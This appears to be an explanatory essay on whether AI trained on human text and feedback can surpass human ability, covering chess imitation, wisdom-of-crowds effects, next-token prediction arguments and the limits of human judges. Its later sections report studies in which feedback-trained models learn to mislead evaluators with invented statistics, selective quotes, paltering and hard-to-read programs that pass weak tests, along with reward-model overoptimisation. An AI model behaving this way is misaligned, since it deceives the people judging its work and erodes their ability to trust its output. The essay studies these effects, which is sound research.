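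A larger experiment, described in *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), also supports this view. Badanin trained a 210-million-parameter transformer on 1.07 billion games between players rated at least 1800. The model scored 1837 on a scale based on Stockfish when it always played the legal move it gave the highest probability. That scale isn't comparable to Lichess ratings, so the result doesn't show whether the model outplayed the players it learned from. Badanin then trained the model further on games by stronger players, which raised its score to 1890, and made 14 copies that each imitated one top player.

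All 14 copies stayed within 40 rating points of 1890, far below the players they imitated. The copy of the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura moved furthest towards its player's style and lost the most strength, ending at 1850. Matching more of a grandmaster's moves evidently doesn't make a network play as well as a grandmaster if it can't reproduce the thinking behind those moves.

None of this shows a model inventing anything. *Transcendence* itself states that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

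### Denoising, selection and generalisation

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to people who know different things. They built a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs about this world, wrote paragraphs about it. The researchers trained a language model on the paragraphs and tested how many of the true facts it could complete. Because the names were invented, the model couldn't already know the answers.

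They call the voting effect skill denoising. Each expert knew a random share of the facts and was wrong about the rest, independently of the others. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right when it always gave its most likely answer, but did only about as well as a single expert at a temperature of 1. About 20 experts agree on a typical fact while the other 80 split their votes among many wrong answers, so the correct answer gets the most votes without anything close to a majority. Denoising therefore needs experts who are wrong in different ways.

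Skill selection is close to Cunningham's specialisation. The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 subject areas, gave the experts different specialities, and varied how strictly they kept to them. Under the strictest setting, experts never wrote about a subject they knew nothing about, while under the loosest they wrote down a fifth of its facts, all of them wrong. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, the model got nearly everything right if there were enough experts, and it did better the more they kept to their own subjects. Skill selection therefore needs people who know different things and write mostly about what they know.

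For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both only if

E[(*rₐ* − *r_b*)(*gₐ* − *g_b*)] > 0.

Here *rₐ* is how well expert *a* does on a question, and *gₐ* is the chance that a text on that question comes from *a*. On the whole, experts who do better on a question must write more of the texts on it.

Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of law questions and 30% of medical questions correctly, and a doctor does the reverse. On a test with equal parts of each, both score 60%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that samples from the text is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time. If they write equally about both subjects, it is right 60% of the time, and if each writes 80% of the text on the other's subject, 42%. The model can reach 78% without sampling at a low temperature. The proof that plain sampling can't beat the best demonstrator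 doesn't apply here, because it assumes that everyone is equally likely to answer each question.

Cunningham's model includes the same danger. If two people each write about everything, he expects an AI trained on their writing to learn roughly the average of their beliefs and do worse than each person on the subjects that person knows. Badanin found a similar problem when he used two language models to describe chess games. One often described sacrifices that had never happened, and 18% of its descriptions contradicted the board, compared with under 5% of the other's. Smaller models trained on both sets of descriptions contradicted the board 14% to 19% of the time, while those trained only on the more accurate set did so about 4% to 5% of the time.

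Developers can try to work out whom to trust. *REALM* (2026) describes a way to estimate annotators' expertise using only the record of who gave which label. The method treats each label as a mixture of the right answer and a random guess, and learns the proportions for each person. This should help with careless annotators. But people who share a misconception don't guess at random, so a method like this could easily rate them as experts because they agree with each other.

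Skill generalisation, the remaining type, covers questions that no expert can answer alone. One expert might know who wrote a film and another might know which award that writer won, so neither knows which award the film's writer won. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on 6 million paragraphs of single facts, plus up to 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. They then tested it on two-step questions that required facts from two experts.

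| Method | Correct on questions across two experts |
|---|---|
| Guessing from simple word associations | 20% |
| Trained on all 80,000 two-step examples | 34% |
| The same, with single facts phrased in varied ways | 37% |
| Allowed to write down the intermediate step | over 60% |

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, so this type needs data with many combinations of facts. Varied wording also helps a little. Writing down the intermediate step turns the problem back into selection, because some expert knows the answer to each half.

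The researchers explain why a model should learn to combine facts. Memorising 80,000 two-step answers would take a table with 80,000 entries. Storing the 54,500 single facts and looking up two in succession would take fewer entries, plus a small fixed addition for the extra step. A learner that prefers the simplest explanation would use the second method, and could then answer every two-step question. Real training fell well short of this. The actual model knew nearly all the single facts but answered only about a third of the cross-expert questions when it didn't write down the intermediate step.

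Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover skill discovery. In all their experiments, some expert already knew the right answer or the facts needed to derive it. A new chess strategy or scientific concept may not follow from any recorded facts, so the framework can't predict when a model would find one. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) gives modest evidence that discovery is possible. Given only five whole numbers, a transformer had to recover a combination of operations that was absent from its training and write out the derivation. Its success suggests that the transformer architecture doesn't prevent discovery, but doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce the same ability.

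### Errors that everyone shares

Adding more people helps much less if their errors are related. Suppose the errors of *n* people average zero, each with variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. The expected squared error of their averaged answer is then

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, 100 people bring the error down to 0.208σ² and a million to almost exactly 0.2σ². Five people with independent errors would do as well as the million. The amount of human text is therefore a poor guide to how much voting can improve on it.

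*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports a similar pattern in groups of language models. When a program learned how much weight to give each model's answer, the weights depended more on how unrelated the model's errors were to the others' than on its individual performance. Human groups with less correlated judgments are also more accurate, even if their members are no better individually. AI may make people's judgments more correlated because many forecasters can now privately consult the same authoritative system, as *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out. If they do, later models will learn from people whose mistakes have a common source.

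A model might still learn to tell truth from error without a majority to follow. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers on 5,000 mathematics problems, each worked once correctly and once incorrectly. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in this data would give the correct working a probability of one half.

When the mistakes were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct working 59%, measured against every mistake the program that generated the errors could have made. Smaller models showed no such preference. The more common test, which compares the right answer with a single wrong one, would have greatly exaggerated the effect by putting the figure at 87%. When one consistent false rule produced all the mistakes for a type of problem, the correct working got only 43.5% to 48.8%, whatever the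 size of the model. Krestnikov attributes the results below 50% to the wrong answers being slightly shorter.

The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a derivation. With that rule, the largest of these models slightly favoured the truth, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for it. In a related experiment, he made it possible for models of up to 3 billion parameters to learn which wrong answer went with which problem, and the correct share dropped from 55% to 43%. The models are small and the errors artificial, but the results suggest that a widespread misconception with its own logic is much harder to filter out than the same number of careless slips.

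Badanin's chess descriptions show both effects in one system. A small model that learned from the better teacher, and always gave its most likely description, matched the teacher's claims more closely than the teacher's own second attempt did, because it had removed the teacher's random variation. But 4.5% of its descriptions contradicted the board, about the same share as the teacher's. When Badanin retrained it only on examples that passed an automatic check against the board, the share fell to 0.5%. The check supplied information that wasn't in the teacher's descriptions, much as Rodriguez Dominguez's theory of human supervision would suggest.

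Language models have the same problem with human text. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), base models can repeat factual errors in their training data, though later training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### Questions nobody can answer, and matters of opinion

Pooling can help even with questions that almost everyone gets wrong. Suppose a chess position has 30 legal moves, and players find the best one only 5% of the time, choosing each of the others about 3.3% of the time. Any one player will probably fail, but a model that has seen enough players' choices can identify the best move because it is the most common. But many questions are hard because a wrong answer is tempting, and then the wrong answer wins the vote. If people's answers contain no information about the right one, voting can't reveal it, and the model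 must combine facts, as in the house-price example, or bring better assumptions to the data.

Where human opinion defines the right answer, a model that learns from many people can be more accurate than any one of them. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared GPT-4.5 with 555 people at predicting the group's average rating. The model came closer to the average than all 555. When it had to answer in whole numbers, as the people did, it still beat 553.

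That is enough for Cunningham's strong grade. But the medium benchmark is the error of the averaged answer, which is zero here by definition, so a model can at best tie with it. Content moderation is similar, because companies usually treat the majority vote of paid raters, or a senior employee's considered judgment, as the correct decision.

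## The view that predicting human text takes more than human ability

Pooling people's answers can only draw on what those answers contain. But much of what people write isn't an answer to anything. It records what the writers measured, looked up or calculated, and predicting such a record can be much harder than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that training on human text therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model passes human level. (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models.)

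### Products of primes and results sections

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer might pick 83 and 97, multiply them, and write "8051, 83, 97". A model that predicts the text from left to right gets 8051 first and has to find a factor to predict 83. If it tried dividing by each prime in turn, it would succeed on the 23rd attempt. It could then divide 8051 by 83 to get 97. If the list gave the factors first, the model would only need to multiply, as the writer did.

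Suppose a model can't factor and knows only that the smaller factor is one of the 25 primes below 100. If it gives each the same probability, its log loss on that number is ln 25, or about 3.2, while a model that can factor has a loss of zero. Training therefore favours learning to factor, although the writer never had to do it. A computer can multiply two primes hundreds of digits long almost instantly, but recovering them from the product is so hard that RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on that difficulty. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to factor such products, but he uses the example to show that a predictor may need more ability than the writer.

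This is consistent with the earlier result that an imitator minimizes its loss by matching human proportions. Those proportions depend on the text so far. After "8051" the next number is always 83, so the imitator has to factor 8051 to match them.

The results section of a scientific paper is a more practical case. Suppose a researcher gives a drug to 200 patients and writes that their blood pressure fell by eight points, which she didn't know before the experiment. A model that has read her description of the methods has to predict that number. The number came from the drug and the patients' bodies, so even knowing exactly what the researcher believed when she designed the study wouldn't be enough to predict it.

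*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, works through one step of such training. A doctor's report describes a hospital patient who becomes confused and starts to tremble, then gives the patient's blood ammonia level. The model gives "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal" 20%, but the next word is "normal". The model had to predict a measurement that the doctor only had to write down. Training slightly weakens whatever in the model favoured "elevated" and strengthens whatever favoured "normal", and many such steps should improve its grasp of medicine. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 newsletter, extends this to a disease that no doctor understands. Doctors can record its symptoms without a theory of the disease, but a model that learned to predict them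 accurately would need something like a theory.

Even a perfect predictor is limited by the information in the text. If nothing earlier in the report bears on the ammonia level, the best possible prediction is a probability equal to the share of such patients whose level is normal.

The online essay *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggests thinking of the whole universe as the writer of the internet, with people as the part that does the typing. It gives the example of games between copies of the chess engine Stockfish that people post online. Predicting those moves well requires playing at Stockfish's level. This is weaker support than the drug trial, because the moves come from a system that is already superhuman, as in distillation. The essay claims only that human authorship sets no limit, and grants that a given network may be unable to learn to play chess that well.

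Yudkowsky also applies his argument to mistakes, saying that an actress who knows a man well enough to reproduce his errors on stage isn't as error-prone as he is. He adds that people spend hours polishing text that a model must predict with a fixed number of computing steps per token. Byrnes sees that fixed number of steps as a reason to expect a limit. Both can be right, because Yudkowsky is describing what the task rewards and Byrnes is describing what a transformer can do.

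### Imitating a master and beating him

In 2018 Yudkowsky made a related claim, which a commenter called Eli quotes and annotates. Yudkowsky thinks it would be harder to build a program whose play a scholar couldn't tell from that of Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master, than to build one that could beat Shusaku. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Eli's explanation is that there are many ways to be as good as Shusaku, but perhaps only one way to be indistinguishable from him.

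The history of chess programs fits this claim. Engines could beat every human long before Maia, and even Maia fails to predict many moves by ordinary players. But the claim is about exact imitation. An inexact imitator can easily be weaker than the person it copies, as Badanin's copies of top players were.

### Replies from Christiano and Kulveit

Two long replies to Yudkowsky's post accept that predicting text can take more than human ability, but question how much follows from this. In one, Christiano points out that a model can keep getting better at predicting text more or less indefinitely, and that GPT models are nowhere near the upper limit. The difficulty of predicting text perfectly is therefore weak evidence about them.

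An analogy from the same discussion is a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is in some sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of the time may just be picking moves at random. Christiano also thinks matching GPT-4 at predicting text is probably much easier than matching a human at the things humans do.

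In the other reply, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects to Yudkowsky's statement that GPT's task is harder than being a human. Brains also predict what their senses will report, and that task has no upper limit either. A friend of Kulveit's analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider, which required his brain to predict patterns in the debris of enormous numbers of particle collisions. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same comparison, citing predictive coding, a theory in which the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensation. If people face an unlimited prediction task yet have only human abilities, such a task evidently doesn't guarantee unlimited ability.

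Kulveit thinks what a system learns depends on how it can best use its limited resources. Random errors are hardly worth predicting, and often the simplest way to predict a systematic error is to reproduce the process that caused it. For example, the simplest way to predict the sums of a pupil who always forgets to carry the one may be to add the way he does, which would make the model more like another pupil than like Yudkowsky's actress.

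Yudkowsky answered that he was rebutting one argument, that a model trained to imitate human text would have no use for abilities people lack. He agreed that GPT's task is not harder in principle than the tasks people evolved to solve. His rebuttal succeeds, but it only removes a reason to expect a ceiling on ability and doesn't show how capable any actual model will become. One reviewer of the post considered the question academic by 2024, because developers were by then training models on much more than human text.

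### What a model has learned and what it shows

Even if pretraining gave a base model more medical knowledge than any doctor has, its answers might not show that knowledge, because a base model continues text. If the text is a question to a well-known cardiologist, the most likely continuation is the answer the cardiologist would give, including any mistakes, and a better model would reproduce those mistakes more accurately.

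This is why, in Cunningham's Venus example, giving the model the opening of a log entry may get a better answer than asking it a question. If someone asked whether the astronomers' records contained an undiscovered cycle, the model would reply that there was no known pattern, as a scientist of the time would. But researchers could have it predict log entries for many dates and perhaps find the cycle in those.

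Commenters on Yudkowsky's post discussed the same issue for chess. One argued that a model trained only on human games would mostly learn to model the psychology of players like Magnus Carlsen, and that Stockfish would beat it easily. Another replied that texts often state an outcome before describing what led to it. If the record of each training game began with the winner's name, a user could get better moves for White by starting the prompt with a line saying that White wins.

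The earlier chess position shows roughly how much this might help. The rook retreat accounts for 10% of all the club players' moves there, but 17% of the moves in games they went on to win. The losing pawn capture falls from 60% to 43%. A model that chose moves in the winners' proportions would win 47% of the time instead of 41.5%, still far below the 70% for always retreating the rook.

Christiano suggests testing where a model's useful ability comes from by comparing two ways of forecasting a news story: having the model predict how the story will turn out, and having it predict a person's step-by-step reasoning about how the story will turn out. If the second method works better, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of thought. If the first works better, the model has learned something about news that people don't put into words. He thinks each method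 is better in some ways, and that copying human reasoning is more useful for most economically important work.

How easy it is to bring out hidden ability depends on how the network stores it. One speculative idea, from an online discussion of models that imitate many people, is that a large enough model would learn a single superhuman body of knowledge and reasoning, along with restrictions that make it sound like particular people. A little further training might then remove those restrictions. *What kinds of algorithms do multi human imitators learn* describes an alternative in which the network first estimates what kind of person wrote the prompt, which activates some knowledge and suppresses the rest. In that case, further training couldn't easily combine the abilities of different people.

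One participant in the discussion thought it would be remarkable if no prompt or training could draw on everything a model had read. Another replied that it was still quite plausible that no single prompt could do so. For example, some of the model's knowledge might come out only when the prompt sounded like an American gun-rights activist.

### People and models at guessing the next token

The simplest test of Yudkowsky's argument is to have people do the model's training task. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues built an online game in which 60 players read ordinary web text and guessed each next token before seeing it. The players were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, a model from 2020, was right 56% of the time, and a model with only 125 million parameters, small even then, beat every player. Practice didn't help much.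 The seven players who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

The players weren't used to how models divide words into tokens, and the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. In a second game, players estimated probabilities instead of making a single guess. They again did worse than small models, though partly because people are bad at giving accurate probabilities.

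So models had passed people at the training task while still writing much worse than people. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh every plausible one, including details that don't affect whether the text makes sense. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have outperformed people by storing more general knowledge, and that good next-token predictors may still be poor at planning. The result confirms that training on human text can make a model better than people at predicting that text, but a model can evidently reach this point without becoming superhuman at anything people would pay for.

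### Predicting the results of experiments

Predicting experiments is a better test, because the answer is valuable and people can't look it up. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Each item pairs a real abstract with a copy that has the same background and methods but different results. For example, the copy might swap the roles of two brain regions. The task is to pick the real abstract.

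The 171 neuroscience experts were right 63.4% of the time, or 66.2% counting only answers from the fifth who rated themselves most knowledgeable about each item. The language models averaged 81.4%.

Luo and colleagues calculated how surprising each version of an abstract was to the model, a measure based on its log loss, and counted the less surprising version as its choice, rather than asking it which abstract was real. This is close to giving Cunningham's model the opening of an observation instead of a question. Base models did better than versions adapted for conversation. The researchers suspect that the adaptation interferes with scientific inference, which would mean that chatbots show less than their base models have learned.

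The models did much worse when given only the altered sentences, so they were using the background and methods. But choosing between two results is easier than predicting one without being given options. Scientists also write an abstract's background after they know how the study came out, so it may hint at the result. The experts read the same background, though, and still did worse than the models. The items that were hard for people were mostly not the ones that were hard for models. Difficulty correlated at only 0.15 between people and models, compared with 0.75 between one model and another.

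*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could predict which of two AI research ideas with the same goal, such as two ways to get past a chatbot's safeguards, had done better in published tests. Without extra training, GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time. After training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons, it was right 77% of the time on 1,585 new ones, each involving at least one idea published after its original training data ended.

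A little training seems to have brought out ability that GPT-4.1 already had, though the 6,000 examples may also have taught it something new. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45% to 54%, so GPT-4.1's larger gain also depended on what it already had. Part of the gain may also come from greater consistency, because the researchers asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and marked the model wrong if its answers disagreed. Training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering left it at about 48%, which suggests that the useful knowledge was tacit.

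Wen and colleagues compared their full system, which could also search earlier papers, with 25 researchers on 45 pairs of ideas about language models. The system got 64.4% right and a majority vote of five researchers per pair got 48.9%, a difference of only seven pairs. Choosing the best researcher on each topic after the fact raised the human score to 60%. On 35 unpublished ideas, which no model could have read about, the system scored 63.6%.

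Models look less impressive when researchers ask them outright about the natural sciences. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, wrote 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Some were multiple choice, while others required a written prediction or a number. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26%, and experts in the relevant subfields scored about 20%. (Developers have since released several stronger generations of models.)

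The experts were much better than the models at recognising which questions they could answer. They got about 5% right when they thought only an experiment could settle the matter, and about 80% when they thought the result was clearly predictable. The models got about 20% right regardless of how predictable they rated the result, though they did better on questions the experts considered predictable. Background facts chosen by experts raised the models' scores by about three percentage points, but background the models wrote themselves usually lowered them.

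In BrainBench, the models' confidence did track their accuracy. Luo and colleagues measured confidence by how much more surprising one abstract was to the model than the other, while Sehwag and colleagues had the models rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. The results may differ partly because models' self-ratings don't capture everything they have learned, although the tests also differ in subject and format.

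Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models a series of real results from biology and asked for the probability that a hypothesis was true. They graded the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. If 30% of hypotheses are true, a forecaster who ignores the evidence and always says 30% scores 0.21. Without special training, even leading models did about as well as such a forecaster. The models were systematically underconfident, so they may have drawn the right conclusions from the evidence but moved their probabilities too little.

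News stories were another of Yudkowsky's examples of text that no human could have predicted. AGI Friday reports that in mid-2026 the writer Scott Alexander announced that AI had reached the level of superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events. He offered to concede that he was wrong if AI wasn't clearly better than the best of them within one to two years. The newsletter put the chance that AI forecasters would soon be "wildly superhuman" at no more than 15%.

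## Whether people can judge work better than they can do it

A model trained on human feedback learns from people's opinions of its work, so how much it improves depends on how well they judge. The woman in Cunningham's example, who recognises a persuasive slogan but can't write one, could train a model to write better slogans than hers. If she couldn't tell good slogans from bad ones, the model would learn nothing useful from her ratings. The better people are at judging work than at doing it, the further feedback can improve a model beyond their own performance.

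Suppose a model answers 10% of hard questions correctly, about as many as the person judging it would. She accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, she accepts 9 of the 10 right ones and 9 of the 90 wrong ones, so half of the answers she accepts are right. If the model keeps trying until she accepts an answer, which takes between five and six attempts on average, it is right five times as often as she would be.

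Now suppose she accepts 30% of wrong answers. She still catches most mistakes, but 27 wrong answers get through along with the 9 right ones, and only a quarter of the accepted answers are right. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds after judging = odds before judging × (share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted).

The model starts with odds of 1 to 9 of being right, or 10%. The stricter judge multiplies those odds by 9, raising them to 1 to 1, or 50%. The more lenient judge multiplies them by 3, raising them to 1 to 3, or 25%. If the model had started out right half the time, even the lenient judge would have brought it to 75%. A judge therefore needs to be most reliable on questions where right answers are rarest. These tend to be the hardest questions, on which she is probably least reliable.

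### What training does to the mistakes that remain

Training changes the answers a model produces, whereas filtering only selects among them. Suppose the stricter judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Of the 100 answers, she accepts 9 right ones and 9 convincing wrong ones, and rejects 1 right one and 81 unconvincing wrong ones. If training makes all the accepted answers more likely in the same proportion, until the model produces nothing else, she will accept every answer but only half will be right.

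The model's accuracy has improved from 10% to 50%. But her approval rate has risen from 18% to 100%, and she now accepts all of its mistakes instead of a tenth of them. This is because training has left only the mistakes she can't catch, not because her judgment has got worse.

Her verdicts also reward convincing wrong answers as much as right ones. If inventing a plausible source is easier than finding a real one, training may teach the model to invent sources, and its accuracy can then fall while her approval keeps rising.

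*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) concludes that a model can't exceed its judge's ability to tell good from bad. The paper's own calculation suggests this is too strong for simple selection. Suppose a judge scores *N* answers and picks the highest, and her scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality. If scores and quality both follow bell curves, the average gain in quality is ρ times what a perfect judge would gain. The best of 100 answers is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so a judge with ρ = 0.5 gains about 1.25, and a little more with 1,000 answers. A mediocre judge therefore slows progress without stopping it, as long as her errors stay random. Training a model against her scores makes those errors systematic. The paper cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which a model trained against a fixed, learned imitation of a judge kept scoring higher while its real quality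 peaked and then fell.

### Backflips, summaries and a plate of tomatoes

The early experiments mostly went well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train programs on tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A network learned to predict these choices by giving each moment a reward. If the rewards in the two clips add up to *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

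exp(*R*₁)/(exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

If one clip's total predicted reward is 1 higher than another's, the predicted chance that a person will prefer it is 73%. The robot practised by reinforcement learning to maximise its predicted reward while people compared clips of its latest attempts.

A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour. Nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip or control the robot's joints by hand. On eight standard simulated tasks, training on 700 human comparisons generally worked nearly as well as training on the real reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. With human feedback, the program never got past the first level of Q\*bert. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same method trained on the game's score, because people gave it credit for any progress towards passing other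 cars.

The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a program that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies became very long. They could correct this by continuing to ask people about the program's current behaviour, which works if people can see what is wrong with it.

Summaries were a better test of taste. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained language models to write the kind people preferred. After an adjustment for length, judges preferred summaries from the larger of these models to those written by the posters about 65% of the time. A smaller model trained on feedback beat the human summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained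 only to imitate human summaries.

Training on the judges' preferences thus led the model to write better summaries than the human ones it first learned from. But those were quick notes by people posting on a website. The researchers couldn't afford a comparable set of high-quality summaries, and better writers might have matched the model.

A little training against the predicted preferences improved the summaries, but a lot made them worse, and eventually the predictor gave higher scores to summaries people liked less. Stiennon and colleagues limited this by reducing the reward as the model drifted from its original way of writing. As in Pong, the judges could tell that something had gone wrong, and the weak point was the network that predicted their preferences.

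In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) had operators attempt three tasks by steering robot arms through a virtual-reality headset. The researchers observe that the operators almost always failed but could say at once what went wrong, for example that a plate had tilted too far. The researchers' system, GLIDE, turns such failures into rules that correct a command before the robot carries it out. One rule keeps the two grippers level while they carry a plate.

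| Task | Operator alone | With an expert's rules | With GLIDE's rules | Trained robot with GLIDE's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a plate of tomatoes | 0% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Hand over a marker and stand it upright | 10% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Pour wine into a glass | 0% | 60% | 90% | 60% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials. The robots in the last column learned by imitating the operators' assisted attempts, including the failed ones. Without the rules, the same trained robots succeeded 0%, 40% and 40% of the time.

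This is weaker evidence about human judgment than it seems, because a coding agent, not the operators, guessed the likely failures from a description of the task, studied recordings of the attempts and rewrote the rules. Operators could add comments but didn't have to diagnose anything. The expert's column is stronger evidence, since a person wrote those rules and they raised success from almost nothing to 60% on two of the tasks. It also suggests that an explanation can be much more useful than a rating. If all ten attempts fail, a robot can learn what to change from an explanation such as "the plate tilted", but not from ten ratings of "failed".

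### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge a language model's work when its flaws are hard to see. They had 35 people judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each, and ten students judge short programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators could consult the passage or run the program. The researchers, who knew the right answers, compared the evaluators' verdicts on work the model produced before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

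| What the model learned to satisfy | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted ratings of answers to such questions | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Predicted preferences of ordinary chatbot users | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Simple tests of the kind evaluators write for programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. This is worse than the earlier example, where training replaced many wrong answers with right ones. If the judge in that example went from accepting 30% of wrong answers to accepting 48%, the share of her accepted answers that were right would fall from 25% to 17%.

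The trained model had learned to back up wrong answers with invented statistics, carefully chosen quotations and more consistent arguments. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on the few tests they wrote themselves, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while a clearer program from before training passed 58% but had an error that was easy to find. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort.

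When the researchers rewarded the same models for being correct, correctness improved and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests the feedback was the cause. But the models were small, at about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with a day for each program would surely have caught more mistakes. The feedback on programs also used a stand-in for human ratings, which was whether the program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests per program.

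Later work found a similar pattern in sales talk and other persuasive text. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), feedback training raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a test in which an assistant recommends products, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

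Some judgments may not be stable enough to learn from. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often answer questions about values without having a settled opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A model trained on the original labels would have learned a good deal about how people answer when they have no settled opinion.

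### Easier, equal and harder

The backflip and the faulty program differ in how much of the work a judge has to redo. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who can check an answer can in principle find one, by trying candidates until one passes. The advantage of judging is avoiding that search. Anybody can tell whether a four-digit lock has opened, but finding the code may take 10,000 attempts. Judging is therefore much easier than doing for puzzles, factoring numbers and other problems with a quick, reliable check.

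Judging is usually also easier than doing for physical skills whose failures are plain to see, and for short pieces of writing. In creative work, judgments are only approximate, so choosing by them raises average quality but doesn't guarantee that any particular choice is good. *The Future of Facts* (2026) adds memory as another example, since picking a name from a list is easier than recalling it. The paper also notes that language models can rate a stronger model's output above their own without being able to match it, much as readers can admire novels they couldn't write.

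Judging is about as hard as doing when the only way to check an answer is to work it out again. This is true of adding a column of figures, and nearly true of quiet chess positions, where checking whether a move is best takes most of the calculation needed to find it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that judging can't be harder than doing if there is only one right answer, because anyone able to produce that answer can compare it with the one given.

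Judging work can be harder than doing it when many answers are acceptable and the wrong ones look like the right ones, as with long programs, research papers and legal arguments. A programmer can write one working program in whatever style she finds easiest to get right. To judge someone else's, she has to decide whether an unfamiliar and perhaps badly organised program has a flaw anywhere. Having many right answers isn't enough by itself to make judging harder, since naming an odd number and recognising one are both trivial. Plans that take years to produce results are harder still to judge, because there are no results to check yet.

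Judging an answer is easier than writing down in advance what would make an answer good. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that language models judge a proposed answer more easily than they list every acceptable one. An automatic grader that relies on such a list will mark a good answer wrong if nobody thought to include it.

Judging work can be easier than doing it, even in difficult subjects. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three leading models wrote solutions to very hard mathematics problems and then checked their own steps, and people marked both. Each model judged more steps correctly than it wrote correctly. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both measures, so the models must have caught some of their mistakes. This result may not extend to work such as business strategy, which usually doesn't divide into steps as neatly as mathematics does.

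### A weak teacher and a strong student

So far the judge has been roughly as able as the worker. If the worker is much more able, there is a theoretical reason to expect trouble. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats the judge as a channel that can carry only so much information. Suppose she could want any of *M* equally likely things, and her feedback carries *C* bits of information about which. A learner that has to identify what she wants is then wrong with probability at least

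1 − (*C* + 1)/log₂ *M*.

With 1,024 possibilities and 4 bits, that is 1 − 5/10, or half the time. As with Rodriguez Dominguez's error floor, more labels from her don't help if her own understanding is the limit. But the bound assumes that the learner has no other information about what she wants, and a model trained on much of the internet has plenty.

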